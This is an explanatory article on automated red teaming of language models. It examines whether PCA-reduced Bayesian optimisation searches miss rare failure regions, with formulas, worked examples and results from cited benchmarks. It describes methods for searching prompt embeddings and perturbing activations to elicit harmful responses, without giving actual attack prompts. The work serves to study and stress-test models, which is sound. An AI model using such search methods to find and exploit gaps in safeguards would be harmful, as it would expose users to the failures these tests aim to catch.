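# Do PCA subspaces miss rare failures when Bayesian optimisation searches an AI model?

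## Searching an AI model for rare failures

Red teaming means attacking a system so that its makers learn of its faults before anyone else does. When the system is a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, the attack is usually a prompt, and the fault is a response the developer does not want, such as an insult or working instructions for a weapon. People first did this by hand. Since around 2022, researchers have increasingly used other programs to write or pick the prompts, send them to the model and score the responses.

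Some failures are so rare that even thousands of prompts will probably miss them. Bayesian optimisation is a method for getting more information from a small number of trials. After each trial, it updates a statistical model of the results and uses that model to choose the next one. It works best when there are only a few numbers to vary, but a language model has hundreds or thousands. So people sometimes first use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which a set of data varies most, then search only along those directions. But reaching a rare failure may require moving in a direction that PCA dropped.

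### Red teaming as search

A search for failures needs a score to maximise. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) defines one for chatbots and image generators. The tester sends an input to the model, and a classifier gives the response a score between −1 and 1, here called the *failure score*. A response that scores above a threshold, 0 in this paper, counts as a failure, and the inputs that lead to failures make up the *failure region*. The tester sees only the responses and scores, not the model's internals, and has a limited number of queries, between 5,000 and 20,000 in the paper's experiments.

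Adaptive search finds more failures with that budget. In a contest on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports 47 validated vulnerabilities for adaptive search, against 12 for human experts and 18 for fixed attack templates on the same budget. But nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the model had, so the count doesn't show what share the search found or whether the 47 were the easy ones.

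*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) measures how rare a failure is by its probability under a distribution of inputs D. This is the probability that the output of the model M has some yes-or-no property C when the input x is drawn at random from D, written Pr[C(M(x)) = 1]. An estimate from n random draws is nearly always zero when that probability is well below 1/n.

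When Lee and colleagues picked questions at random from a pool of a million machine-written ones, the chatbot BlenderBot gave an offensive answer 0.8% of the time, or about 160 times in 20,000 queries, which is too often to count as rare. If a failure has probability 10⁻⁵, 20,000 random queries have about an 18% chance of finding it at least once. At 10⁻⁹, the chance is one in 50,000. Wu and Hilton test their methods on probabilities between those two values, as do Parulekar and Liu (2026) in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Even a one-in-a-billion failure would happen about once a day in a service that answers a billion prompts a day. A failure's probability also depends on the distribution of prompts, which differs greatly between ordinary users and people looking for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards.

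Much of the recent work tries to estimate these probabilities. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), for example, still samples from the model itself but allocates more samples to partial responses that look more likely to end badly. Bayesian optimisation needs to find only one point in the failure region, but it requires a failure score that rises as the search approaches that region. If the score is flat everywhere outside the region, the search can't use earlier trials to choose a direction. The ideal score would be the probability of eventually reaching the failure from the search's current position, but *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that computing this probability already includes solving the original problem. Testers therefore use imperfect scores, and for some failures the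 score may not rise at all before the search reaches them.

### Prompts and activations as search spaces

Bayesian optimisation searches a space of numbers and relies on nearby points behaving alike. Raw text isn't numerical and has no built-in distance with that property, so testers search a numerical representation of it.

One stand-in is the *embedding*, a list of numbers that an encoder program computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The encoder that Lee and colleagues use, all-distilroberta-v1, produces 768 numbers per sentence. Spaces built from one vector per token (a word or piece of a word) have many more dimensions. *Projection-Free Evolution Strategies for Continuous Prompt Search* (2026) treats a prompt of *l* such vectors, with *e* numbers each, as a single point in *l* × *e* dimensions, so fifty vectors of 1,024 numbers give 51,200 dimensions.

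A search may propose any point in such a space, and the tester then has to turn it back into words. This can work well for embeddings of real sentences. The vec2text system drafts a text from the embedding, then repeatedly embeds the draft, compares the two embeddings and corrects the draft. In its strongest reported setting it recovered 92% of 32-token inputs exactly, according to *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026). A point that an optimiser made up is harder to convert, because there may be no sentence with that embedding. According to *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026), adding random noise to an embedding moves it outside the set that real texts occupy, and ordinary inversion becomes unreliable. A tester can avoid inversion by searching only a fixed pool of prompts, as Lee and colleagues do in the simplest version of their method, but the search can then find only what the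 pool contains.

The other space is inside the model. As a language model reads a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. The list has 512 numbers in the small models that Wu and Hilton study and 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. A tester with access to the internals can change these numbers directly. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026) adds a separate small vector δ, capped in size, to each token's activations at one layer. For a 100-token prompt and 4,096 numbers per token, the search would cover 409,600 dimensions. The study uses gradients to find δ, not Bayesian optimisation.

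The altered activations don't need decoding, because the model continues computing from them. However, a failure found this way may be one that no user could ever trigger. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves, under assumptions meant to hold in practice, that adding a steering vector to the activations almost surely produces a state that no prompt produces exactly. This is because one could in principle list all prompts, whereas activations fill a continuum, and a point taken from a continuum will nearly always miss a list. A real prompt may still produce a nearby state and fail in the same way. Parulekar and Liu reduce the problem by fitting a distribution to ordinary activations and keeping their search near it. This makes the failures they find more believable, but it doesn't supply the prompts that would trigger them.

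### The Bayesian optimisation loop

*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes the standard procedure for maximising a function f that is slow to evaluate. Here f(x) is the failure score at point x.

1. Evaluate f at some starting points spread over the space.
2. Fit a *surrogate*, a cheap statistical model of f, to all the points evaluated so far.
3. Find the point that maximises the *acquisition function*, a rule that turns the surrogate's prediction and uncertainty into a single number.
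4. Evaluate f at that point, add the result to the data, and go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The surrogate is nearly always a Gaussian process. It treats the unknown scores as jointly normal, and a function called the *kernel*, k(x, x′), fixes how strongly the scores at two points correlate: strongly if the points are close, weakly if they are far apart. A parameter called the length scale sets how fast the correlation fades. Let y be the vector of scores at the evaluated points, K the matrix of kernel values among those points, k(x) the vector of kernel values between x and each of them, and m the score one would assume before seeing any data. The score at an untried point x then has a normal distribution with mean and variance

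μ(x) = m + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − m)

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)

Near an evaluated point, the prediction is close to that point's score and the uncertainty shrinks toward zero. Far from every evaluated point, k(x) is almost zero, so the prediction returns to m and the uncertainty to its starting value.

The most common acquisition function is expected improvement. It is the average amount by which a trial at x would beat the best score so far, y*, if one counts every disappointing result as zero:

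EI(x) = E[max(f(x) − y*, 0)] = (μ(x) − y*) Φ(Z) + σ(x) φ(Z), where Z = (μ(x) − y*) / σ(x)

Here Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal. Suppose the best failure score so far is 0.50. One candidate, near that best point, has a predicted score of 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Another, in a little-explored area, has a predicted score of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.30. Expected improvement is about 0.004 for the first and 0.025 for the second, so the loop tries the second. A search for rare failures needs to leave promising areas for unfamiliar ones in this way, but the formula only accounts for uncertainty along the coordinates the surrogate receives.

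### What high dimension does to the loop

Frazier notes that most successful applications of Bayesian optimisation have at most 20 dimensions. Spaces with more dimensions are harder to search because the number of regions grows exponentially. Cutting each axis of a box in two gives 32,768 compartments in 15 dimensions, more than a budget of 20,000 queries can visit once each. In 768 dimensions, the number of compartments has 232 digits.

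*Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi, 2025) describes another, more specific way the loop breaks down. The typical distance between random points in a box grows with the square root of the dimension, so two random points are roughly twenty times as far apart in 768 dimensions as in two. Unless the length scale is long, nearly every untried point is then far from all the evaluated ones and has the same prediction and uncertainty as its neighbours. This makes the acquisition function flat across most of the space. In the paper's experiments, the routine meant to maximise that function often did not move from its starting point, and the method behaved like random search.

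Bayesian optimisation can still work in the full space. Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) report in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* that even a linear surrogate, after a geometric correction, matches the best methods on problems with 60 to about 6,000 dimensions. They add that global optimisation is all but impossible when the number of trials is about the same as the number of dimensions. Papenmeier and colleagues attribute good results at around 1,000 dimensions to local search, which makes small changes to the best points found so far. Local search may be enough for tuning a machine, but a rare failure far from the best point so far is harder to find, which makes searching fewer dimensions appealing.

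### Principal component analysis

PCA starts from n data points with d coordinates each. One subtracts the mean x̄ from every point and computes the covariance matrix,

C = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ

whose diagonal entries are the variances of the single coordinates and whose other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. The principal components are the eigenvectors of C, the directions v for which Cv = λv, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance of the data along its direction. Sorted from largest to smallest, these variances form the *variance spectrum*. Dividing one of them by their sum gives the share of variance that its component explains.

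If two coordinates each have variance 10 and their covariance is 9, the points form a thin cloud along the diagonal. Multiplying the covariance matrix by (1, 1) gives (19, 19), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1), so these two vectors are the directions of the principal components, with variances 19 and 1. The first explains 95% of the total variance and the second 5%. Under a *variance threshold* of 95%, a common choice, PCA keeps only the first. A search in this *retained subspace* can only raise or lower both coordinates together. The direction (1, −1), in which one coordinate rises while the other falls, is a *discarded direction*.

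Among all subspaces of a given size, PCA keeps the one that reproduces the original data with the smallest mean squared error. It chooses this subspace from the data alone, without using any score for the model's failures. In *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, Shlens (2014) lists "large variance marks important structure" as one of PCA's assumptions, and calls it strong and sometimes incorrect.

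### Three data sets to fit it on

Whether PCA misses rare failures depends on which of three candidate data sets it is applied to.

*Reference data* are ordinary prompts or activations collected without regard to failure. They are easy to collect because nobody has to score them, and PCA can run on them before the search begins. But if a failure has probability 10⁻⁶, 100,000 ordinary prompts have about a 90% chance of containing no example of it. In that case, the subspace PCA retains reflects how ordinary prompts differ. A *failure direction* is one along which the search must move to enter the failure region. Its inclusion in the subspace depends on whether ordinary prompts also vary along it.

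The *evaluated points* are those the search has already tried, with their scores. Raponi, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *High Dimensional Bayesian Optimization Assisted by Principal Component Analysis*, refit PCA on these points in every round, giving more weight to those with better scores. The subspace can therefore change as the search adds points, but it also depends on where earlier rounds searched, because the points are concentrated there.

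Fitting PCA to *failing points*, those above the threshold, has two drawbacks. First, the tester must already have found some failures, and n failures yield at most n − 1 components, so ten give at most nine directions out of 768. Second, PCA subtracts the mean, which removes whatever all the failures have in common. If every failing point sits at 50 on some axis where ordinary points sit at 0, that axis has no variance among the failures, and PCA ranks it last. The components therefore describe how known failures differ from each other and can miss the direction that leads to them from an ordinary prompt.

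Harmful prompts cannot replace failing points, because a model may well refuse them. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) also found that the dominant activation directions of harmful and useful prompts overlap more than expected by chance, so swapping one kind of prompt for the other may change the retained subspace less than hoped.

### Low variance and low probability

PCA drops the directions in which the data vary least, and a direction's variance is unrelated to how rare the failures along it are. Suppose the two-dimensional cloud described earlier is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of about 4.4 along the diagonal that PCA keeps and 1 along the one it discards. The search can reach a failure that begins 20.7 units out along the kept diagonal, even though its probability is about one in a million. But because the search stays at zero on the discarded diagonal,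 it misses a failure that begins half a unit out in that direction and occurs 31% of the time.

Variance does not determine how likely extreme values are. A standard normal variable has variance 1 and exceeds 9.9 with a probability below 10⁻²². A variable that takes the values 10 and −10 half a percent of the time each, and is otherwise 0, also has variance 1, but it exceeds 9.9 once in 200 draws on average. Language-model activations are heavy-tailed, with a few extreme outliers, and Parulekar and Liu warn that this structure can survive even whitening. Whitening rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated. Uncorrelated directions can still depend on each other, and an extreme value on one can make an extreme value on another far more likely. A failure that requires extreme values on both can then be much more common than one would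 estimate from the variance spectrum.

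## How PCA-assisted Bayesian optimisation chooses its subspace

PCA-BO, an algorithm by Raponi and colleagues, refits PCA to the evaluated points in every round, giving more weight to those that scored better. The evidence on it so far comes from mathematical test functions and a simulated medical problem, not from language models.

### One round of the algorithm

Raponi and colleagues describe the method for minimising a function. A tester wants to maximise the failure score, so we reverse the ranking and keep everything else the same. Let d be the number of dimensions of the full space and n the number of points evaluated so far.

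1. Before the first round, evaluate a starting set of points from Latin hypercube sampling. This cuts each coordinate's range into as many equal slices as there are points and puts exactly one point in each slice.
2. Compute the mean μ of the evaluated points and subtract it from each of them.
3. Rank the points by failure score, with rank 1 for the highest. A point with rank Rᵢ gets the raw weight ln n − ln Rᵢ. Dividing this by the sum of all the raw weights gives the final weight wᵢ.
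4. Multiply each centred point by its weight: x′ᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − μ).
5. Run PCA on the weighted points. If μ′ is their mean, the covariance matrix is C = (1/(n − 1)) Σ (x′ᵢ − μ′)(x′ᵢ − μ′)ᵀ.
6. Keep the first r components, where r is the smallest number whose variances add up to at least 95% of the total. Write them as the rows of a matrix P.
7. Give each evaluated point r new coordinates, zᵢ = P(xᵢ − μ − μ′), and fit the Gaussian process to these coordinates and the scores. The weights play no part here.
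8. Find the z that maximises the penalised expected improvement.
9. Map z back to the full space with x = Pᵀz + μ + μ′, evaluate the failure score at x, add the result to the data and return to step 2.

The penalty in step 8 keeps the search inside its box, the region between the lowest and highest allowed value of each coordinate. If a value of z corresponds to a point outside the box, the acquisition function returns minus the distance from that point to the box. Otherwise, it returns the ordinary expected improvement.

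### Weights and the variance threshold

Without the weights, PCA would have little basis for choosing directions at the start. Antonov, Raponi and colleagues (2022) point out in *High Dimensional Bayesian Optimization with Kernel Principal Component Analysis* that a starting set designed to cover the box evenly has almost the same variance in every direction. If the variances were exactly equal, a 95% threshold in 20 dimensions would keep 19 components, and which direction was dropped would be a matter of chance.

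The weights make the variances unequal. Among 100 evaluated points, the best one gets 4.8% of the total weight, the tenth gets 2.4%, the fiftieth gets 0.7% and the last gets none. The covariance matrix contains the squares of these weights, so if all the points are equally far from the mean, the best point adds 44 times as much variance as the fiftieth, and the top ten add more than half of the total. The weights depend only on the order of the scores, so a point that scores 0.9 when all the others are below 0.2 gets the same weight as one that leads by 0.01.

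Raponi and colleagues intend the leading components to be directions in which the score changes rapidly. This works on a steady slope, where the best points all lie at one end, but not on a long ridge through the middle of the box. The best points on such a ridge are spread along its crest, so PCA ranks the direction of the crest first even though the score hardly changes along it.

Squared weights also make the covariance estimate from a small sample noisier. In 20 dimensions, the experiments below start with at most 50 points. The weighted covariance matrix is then about as unreliable as one from 12 equally weighted points, by the usual formula for effective sample size, here (Σwᵢ²)² / Σwᵢ⁴. Since 12 points span at most 11 directions, PCA would drop several of the 20 directions in the first rounds even if the scores were pure noise.

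### What the map back leaves out

Step 9 determines where the search can go. Take any discarded direction, written as a unit vector q orthogonal to all the kept components. The new point's coordinate along q is

qᵀx = qᵀPᵀz + qᵀμ + qᵀμ′ = qᵀ(μ + μ′)

because Pq = 0. The result doesn't depend on z, so every point the acquisition function could propose in that round has the same coordinate along q.

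That coordinate is almost exactly the mean of the evaluated points. The weights add up to one, so μ′ is the step from the plain mean to the weighted mean, divided by n. With 100 points, it shifts the subspace 1% of the way to the weighted mean, which gives better points more weight. Raponi and colleagues call this correction crucial because it should estimate the centre of the function's contours. With normalised weights, it is too small to do so. The search can reach the edge of the box along the kept directions, but it stays almost exactly at the mean in every other direction.

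The search may therefore be unable to follow up a promising point from its own starting set. Suppose a response counts as a failure above 0.8, and one starting point scores 0.6 because it lies 3 units out along a discarded direction, close to a failure region. The surrogate receives only the kept coordinates, so it records 0.6 at z = 2. Expected improvement then favours points near z = 2. Mapping those points back to the full space puts them at about 0 along the discarded direction, where the score may be 0.1. The surrogate now has scores of 0.6 and 0.1 at nearly the same coordinates and must treat the difference as noise or as a very steep change.

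Raponi and colleagues correctly argue that two evaluated points will almost surely never get identical coordinates, but points that are close together cause the same confusion. The search can pursue the 0.6 only if a later refit turns the subspace towards it.

### Results on ten test functions

The Black-Box Optimization Benchmarking (BBOB) suite is a set of 24 mathematical functions whose minima are known. Raponi and colleagues used the ten hardest to search, F15 to F24, nearly all of which have many local optima. They ran PCA-BO and ordinary Bayesian optimisation 30 times on each function in 10, 20 and 40 dimensions. Each run could make 10D + 50 evaluations in D dimensions (150, 250 or 450), with up to a fifth of them in the starting set.

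At the 95% threshold, PCA-BO dropped about 40% of the dimensions on average. On F15 to F19, whose local optima follow an overall trend, it did at least as well as ordinary Bayesian optimisation and improved steeply in the early rounds. On F20 to F24, where the trend is weak, it tended to do worse than ordinary Bayesian optimisation, especially on F21 and F22.

*Towards Exploratory Landscape Analysis for Large-scale Optimization* (Tanabe, 2021) classifies the same functions more finely, based on expert judgement. F15 and F19 have strong global structure, and F16 to F18 have a medium amount. F20 and F24 are deceptive, meaning that the overall trend can lead a search away from the best optimum. F21, F22 and F23 have no global structure.

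PCA-BO needed 22% more processor time than ordinary Bayesian optimisation in 10 dimensions, 25% less in 20 and 41% less in 40. It saves time fitting the surrogate and maximising the acquisition function because both steps involve fewer coordinates. The number of evaluations stays the same, so the time saved matters little to a tester who is limited by the number of queries.

### Scattered optima and isolated failures

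On F21 and F22, the contour lines form many separate ellipsoids with different orientations. PCA-BO pools the good points from all of them into one covariance matrix, so the resulting components describe the overall spread of those points and may not suit any single ellipsoid. Raponi and colleagues conjecture that this explains the poor results. They suggest fitting PCA locally instead, within a small region or a cluster of points.

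Isolated failures in a language model could cause the same difficulty. A chatbot might insult users after one kind of prompt and reveal private data after a different kind. The direction that leads to the first failure then doesn't help the search find the second, and the average of the two directions may lead to neither.

However, the optima of F21 and F22 are easier to find than a rare failure in that each has a slope around it that can guide the search, whereas a failure score may have none. But the benchmark is stricter than red teaming, because it measures the distance to the single best value, while a tester needs only a point above the threshold. Finding a failure in a model with many separate failure regions could therefore be easier than minimising F21. The benchmark functions also have no input distribution, so the results can't be read as success rates for failures of a given probability.

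### A wider comparison

Santoni, Raponi and colleagues (2023) later tested PCA-BO on all 24 BBOB functions, in up to 60 dimensions, in *Comparison of High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization Algorithms on BBOB*. They compared it with ordinary Bayesian optimisation, random search, the evolutionary algorithm CMA-ES and several methods built for high-dimensional problems. They used three versions of each function and ten runs per version, with the same budget rule of 10D + 50. Two of the four authors, Raponi and Doerr, had also worked on PCA-BO, so the comparison is not fully independent, but its results are often unfavourable to PCA-BO. They set the variance threshold at 90%, so PCA-BO could drop more directions than in the original experiments.

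In 10 dimensions, PCA-BO was often no better than random search, and sometimes worse. This happened even on F1, which Tanabe lists as having a single optimum, strong global structure and no difference in scale between its variables, so weak global structure can't explain the result there. The likely cause is the mapping from the subspace back to the full space, which fixes the dropped directions at the mean of the evaluated points. If all directions matter equally, dropping any of them worsens the result unless the optimum happens to lie at that mean.

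PCA-BO looked much better in higher dimensions, at least early on. In 40 dimensions, PCA-BO and its kernel version beat every other method on F9 and F19 throughout the run. In 60 dimensions, the two were the most likely to reach a given target value with few evaluations, but their progress tended to level off at around 200 evaluations. On F24, for example, they had the best values after 200 evaluations, were about level with the other high-dimensional methods after 400, and were clearly behind TuRBO after 600. TuRBO searches small regions and restarts elsewhere when it gets stuck.

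The plateau matters more to a tester than the fast start, because a search for rare failures has to keep reaching new places until the budget runs out, while a search for common ones can stop early. Santoni and colleagues explain that PCA-BO is often drawn into local optima because it finds good solutions in its low-dimensional subspace. They also suspect that the default settings didn't suit some of the functions, so better tuning might delay the plateau.

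They also found that the PCA methods do well when the main direction of a function's basins lines up easily with the origin, but carry over poorly to other functions. The map back would produce this pattern. The benchmark's box runs from −5 to 5 in every coordinate, so an evenly spread starting set has its mean close to the origin. PCA-BO then holds every discarded coordinate near zero. If the best value of a discarded coordinate is also near zero, dropping that direction does not hurt the search.

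Tanabe tested how much of a function's shape remains after this kind of weighted PCA. Tanabe reduced samples from the BBOB functions to two dimensions, computed statistics there, and gave them as extra inputs to a classifier that had to recognise properties of functions it had not seen in training. With 640 original dimensions, the extra statistics raised the classifier's accuracy from 51% to 58% in recognising how many optima a function has. They made almost no difference for global structure (67% to 68%), and they lowered accuracy from 73% to 67% in recognising whether the variables act independently. Tanabe had warned that such statistics could be misleading because two dimensions can't hold all the information in the original space.

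### Curved subspaces with kernel PCA

A flat subspace can pass through several optima only if they lie close to one plane. Antonov and colleagues therefore replaced PCA with kernel PCA, which can follow a curve. Kernel PCA measures the similarity of two points as k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²) and extracts components from the n × n table of similarities between the n evaluated points, instead of from the covariance of their coordinates. This is equivalent to mapping the points into an infinite-dimensional space and running ordinary PCA there. A flat subspace in that space corresponds to a curved surface in the original space.

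The rank weights are the same as in PCA-BO, and the variance threshold is 90%. The algorithm chooses the γ that needs the fewest components to reach the threshold. If two values tie, it picks the one whose components explain more variance. It recomputes γ and the components only after finding a point that ranks among the best fifth so far, since a poor point would have little weight.

Mapping the chosen z back to the original space is harder in the kernel version than in PCA-BO, which needs only a single matrix multiplication. The kernel version picks d evaluated points at random and searches for a positively weighted sum of them whose kernel coordinates are as close as possible to z. It then clips the result to the box. Many points can fit the same z, and the algorithm takes whichever one it finds.

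As a result, the discarded coordinates are no longer fixed at the mean but set at random. Their range is also narrow, because sums of positive multiples of d points fill only a cone. Flipping the signs of the points in every possible way gives 2ᵈ cones that together fill the space. If the points are spread symmetrically around the origin, one cone therefore contains 1/2ᵈ of all directions on average, or about one in a million in 20 dimensions. A different draw of points gives a different cone, but the draw does not favour high failure scores. Antonov and colleagues propose using the earlier results to guide this choice in future versions.

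The tests covered F15 to F24 in 20, 40 and 60 dimensions, with 50 runs per function and budgets of 100, 200 and 300 evaluations. Both PCA methods clearly beat ordinary Bayesian optimisation on F17 to F20 but did worse on F16. F16 is very rugged and has several equally good optima, so no basin stands out for PCA to detect. A model with many small, equally bad failure regions might resemble F16.

On F21 and F22, the kernel version did about as well as PCA-BO in 20 dimensions and improved faster in higher ones. But it stopped improving sooner, and PCA-BO gradually overtook it. Antonov and colleagues suspect that the curved surface stops changing too early, and suggest learning it from a random subset of the evaluated points so that it keeps changing. A curved surface can connect optima that no plane would, but this doesn't help if the surface stops changing before the search finds them.

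### Fitting PCA once, before the search

A few dozen evaluations are too few to learn a subspace from, so when that is the limit, some researchers fit PCA to reference data and keep the subspace fixed during the search. They don't use rank weights, because the reference data have no scores.

*Towards best practices in low-dimensional semi-supervised latent Bayesian optimization* (2025) applies PCA-assisted Bayesian optimisation to the design of antimicrobial peptides, short protein-like molecules that kill microbes. A generative model represents each peptide as a point in a high-dimensional space, and Bayesian optimisation searches either that space or a PCA subspace of it. Trials in the subspace were more widely spread, covering about 50% more volume on average, and their scores varied more. Restricting a search can therefore make it explore more widely, because its trials are spread over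 fewer dimensions. But the trials still don't vary at all along the directions that PCA discarded.

In *Bayesian optimization on amortized search space*, Fauvel, Pavone and colleagues (2026) used a version of PCA-BO as one of the comparison methods for choosing drug doses for simulated patients with Parkinson's disease. A treatment plan has up to seven daily doses and their times, or 13 free numbers, and the search could try about 50 plans per patient. Their main method uses a neural network that takes a patient's characteristics, such as how fast the body clears the drug, and returns the plan that a simulator predicts to be best.

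To fit PCA, Fauvel and colleagues drew 10,000 sets of characteristics for each patient from the population, passed them through the network and ran PCA on the resulting plans. They kept three components, which explained more than 99% of the variance for every patient. The search then varied three numbers u₁, u₂ and u₃ between 0 and 1, and each choice corresponded to the plan

x(u) = x̄ + Σⱼ (ℓⱼ + uⱼ(hⱼ − ℓⱼ)) vⱼ

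Here x̄ is the average plan, vⱼ is the jth component, and ℓⱼ and hⱼ are the lowest and highest values along it among the 10,000 plans. All other components stayed at their mean. Unlike the original PCA-BO, this search can't go beyond the range of the reference data even along the directions it keeps.

They ran 100 simulated patients through four scenarios. In the first two, the simulator accurately modelled what helps the patient. The search received a noisy score for each plan in one of these, and a comparison with the previous plan in the other. In the third, the best plan lay slightly outside the set that the network could produce. In the fourth, the best plan was picked at random from the whole space.

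PCA-BO did much better than ordinary Bayesian optimisation on the full space in the first three scenarios, although it did worse than the paper's main method in the first two. It lost its advantage over the full-space search in the fourth. PCA-BO was the fastest method timed, taking about 9 seconds of computing per patient against 16 for the full-space search, but this difference hardly matters when a patient tries one plan a day.

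The fourth scenario is the closest to a search for rare failures because its target is unrelated to the reference data. Keeping 99% of the variance didn't help, since that figure describes only the plans that the network rates as sensible. A subspace fitted to ordinary prompts would have the same limitation. But the dosing problem is easier than red teaming, because a plan close to the best one still scores well.

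Fauvel and colleagues also give a formula for what a restricted search loses. Let the *shortfall* be the difference between the best possible score and the best score found after n trials. It splits into two parts:

shortfall = (best score in the full space − best score in the restricted space) + (best score in the restricted space − best score found)

More trials reduce only the second part, because the choice of restricted space fixes the first part in advance. This holds for any restricted space, including a PCA subspace that doesn't change during the search.

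They measured the two parts on a test function whose optimum they could move a distance δ away from a known two-dimensional surface. One search stayed on the surface, while ordinary Bayesian optimisation searched the full space. The average shortfalls after 60 evaluations were:

| Distance δ of the optimum from the surface | Smallest possible shortfall on the surface | Search on the surface | Full space, 6 dimensions | Full space, 32 dimensions |
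|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.037 | 0.688 |
| 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.069 | 0.042 | 0.762 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.256 | 0.048 | 0.854 |

In 32 dimensions, the restricted search did better even when it couldn't reach the optimum, because 60 trials were far too few to search the full space. This is a strong argument for searching a subspace if the goal is a good score.

A search for failures is different, because a response counts only if its score is above the threshold. Suppose a failure requires a shortfall of at most 0.2, and the optimum lies 0.5 from the surface. The restricted search will then never find a failure, however many trials it gets. In 6 dimensions, the full-space search typically finds one within 60 trials. In 32 dimensions it usually doesn't, but it could with more trials.

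## When the variance cut removes a failure direction

Without score weights, PCA decides which directions to keep from their variances alone. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d be the variance spectrum. Under a 95% threshold, PCA drops component j exactly when

λⱼ + λⱼ₊₁ + … + λ_d ≤ 0.05 (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

PCA drops a component if that component and all the smaller ones together hold at most 5% of the variance. It therefore always keeps a component with more than 5%. Whether it keeps a smaller one depends on the rest of the spectrum. If one component has 96% of the variance and another has 4%, PCA drops the second. But in 1,000 dimensions with equal variances, it keeps 950 components that have only 0.1% each. The condition does not depend on the failure score, so PCA can drop a component no matter how strongly it affects the score.

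### Directions that are partly lost

Most failure directions are mixtures of several components, and the cut may remove only part of the mixture. In the thin cloud described earlier, PCA keeps the diagonal (1, 1) and drops (1, −1). Suppose the model fails whenever the first coordinate is more than 6 above its mean. The search can still reach this failure by raising both coordinates by just over 6, a move of about 8.5 units along the diagonal instead of 6 along the first axis. But if the failure also requires the second coordinate to stay within 3 of its mean, no point on the diagonal fails.

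The same geometry works in any number of dimensions. Let u be a failure direction of length 1, and let a = ‖Pu‖ be the length of its projection onto the retained subspace. Then a = 1 if PCA keeps all of u and a = 0 if it keeps none. The search starts from the mean.

- If the model fails everywhere beyond a distance t along u, the search has to travel t/a to get there. It can do so only if its box extends that far.
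- If the failure region is a ball of radius ρ whose centre lies at distance t along u, the retained subspace comes no closer to the centre than t√(1 − a²). The search can enter the ball only if this is at most ρ.

For a ball of radius 2 whose centre is 10 units away, a must be at least 0.98. A small failure region is therefore much easier to miss than a large one in the same direction.

### A change of units

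Variance depends on the units of measurement, so the directions PCA keeps do too. Suppose a treatment plan consists of a dose and a time of day, which vary independently with standard deviations of 10 milligrams and 1 hour. Their variances are 100 and 1, so PCA keeps the dose and drops the time. If someone records the time in minutes instead, its variance becomes 3,600, or 97% of the total, and PCA keeps the time and drops the dose, even though the plans and their effects on the patient haven't changed.

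Activations have no natural unit either. Many networks contain neurons that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one on unchanged. Multiplying such a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten does not change the model's responses, but it makes the variance of that neuron's output a hundred times larger.

Shlens considers it a weakness of PCA that it ignores how the data were recorded. Dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation removes the dependence on units, but assumes that one standard deviation matters equally on every coordinate. Rescaling helps if failures lie along coordinates on which ordinary prompts hardly differ, but does harm if those coordinates contain only noise. *Principal Fitted Components for Dimension Reduction in Regression* (2009) proposes a method that avoids this problem by taking the outcome into account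 and giving equivalent answers after any invertible linear change of coordinates.

### The information-erasure theorem

How much can the cut remove in the worst case? Tembine (2026), in *The Risk Shadow of Principal Component Analysis*, proves that it can remove everything the data reveal about a failure. Write each data point as the mean plus its coordinates along the components,

X = μ + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z_d v_d

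and let Y be 1 if the model fails at X and 0 if it doesn't. The theorem makes two assumptions. The coordinates z₁, …, z_d are independent of each other, and Y depends only on coordinates that PCA discards. It follows that

Pr[Y = 1 | z₁, …, z_r] = Pr[Y = 1]

where z₁, …, z_r are the kept coordinates. Knowing them doesn't change the probability of failure at all.

The kept representation is a function of z₁, …, z_r, and Y is a function of some of the remaining coordinates. These two groups of coordinates are independent, so the kept representation is independent of Y.

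This argument does not depend on the variance threshold or the shape of the distributions. Suppose the kept coordinate has a standard deviation of 1,000 and the discarded one is normal with a standard deviation of 1. PCA then retains 99.9999% of the variance. If the model fails whenever the discarded coordinate exceeds 3.1, about one point in 1,000 fails, and this rate is the same at every value of the kept coordinate.

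Tembine's second theorem shows that, under the same assumptions, the best classifier on the kept coordinates gives the same answer for every point. Suppose the penalty is 100 for a missed failure and 1 for a false alarm. With one failure in 1,000 points, the average penalty per point is 0.1 for calling every point safe and almost 1 for calling every point a failure. The best classifier therefore calls every point safe, which is right 99.9% of the time but misses every failure.

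Tembine describes this setting as the "absolute worst-case configuration". The theorem shows that a complete loss is possible, but not that it is common. Its independence assumption is especially strong, because PCA makes coordinates uncorrelated but not necessarily independent. Tembine also proposes versions of PCA that give more weight to rare and costly points.

One of Tembine's own examples does not meet this condition. Ordinary points lie at (10, 0) and (−10, 0), with a probability of 49% each, and the failing point lies at (0, 1), with a probability of 2%. PCA keeps the first axis, which holds 99.98% of the variance. The kept coordinate identifies every failure, even though it is uncorrelated with the discarded one, because it is 0 at the failing point and 10 or −10 everywhere else. Separating the failures takes two cut-offs on this axis, since, as Tembine notes, no single cut-off is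 enough.

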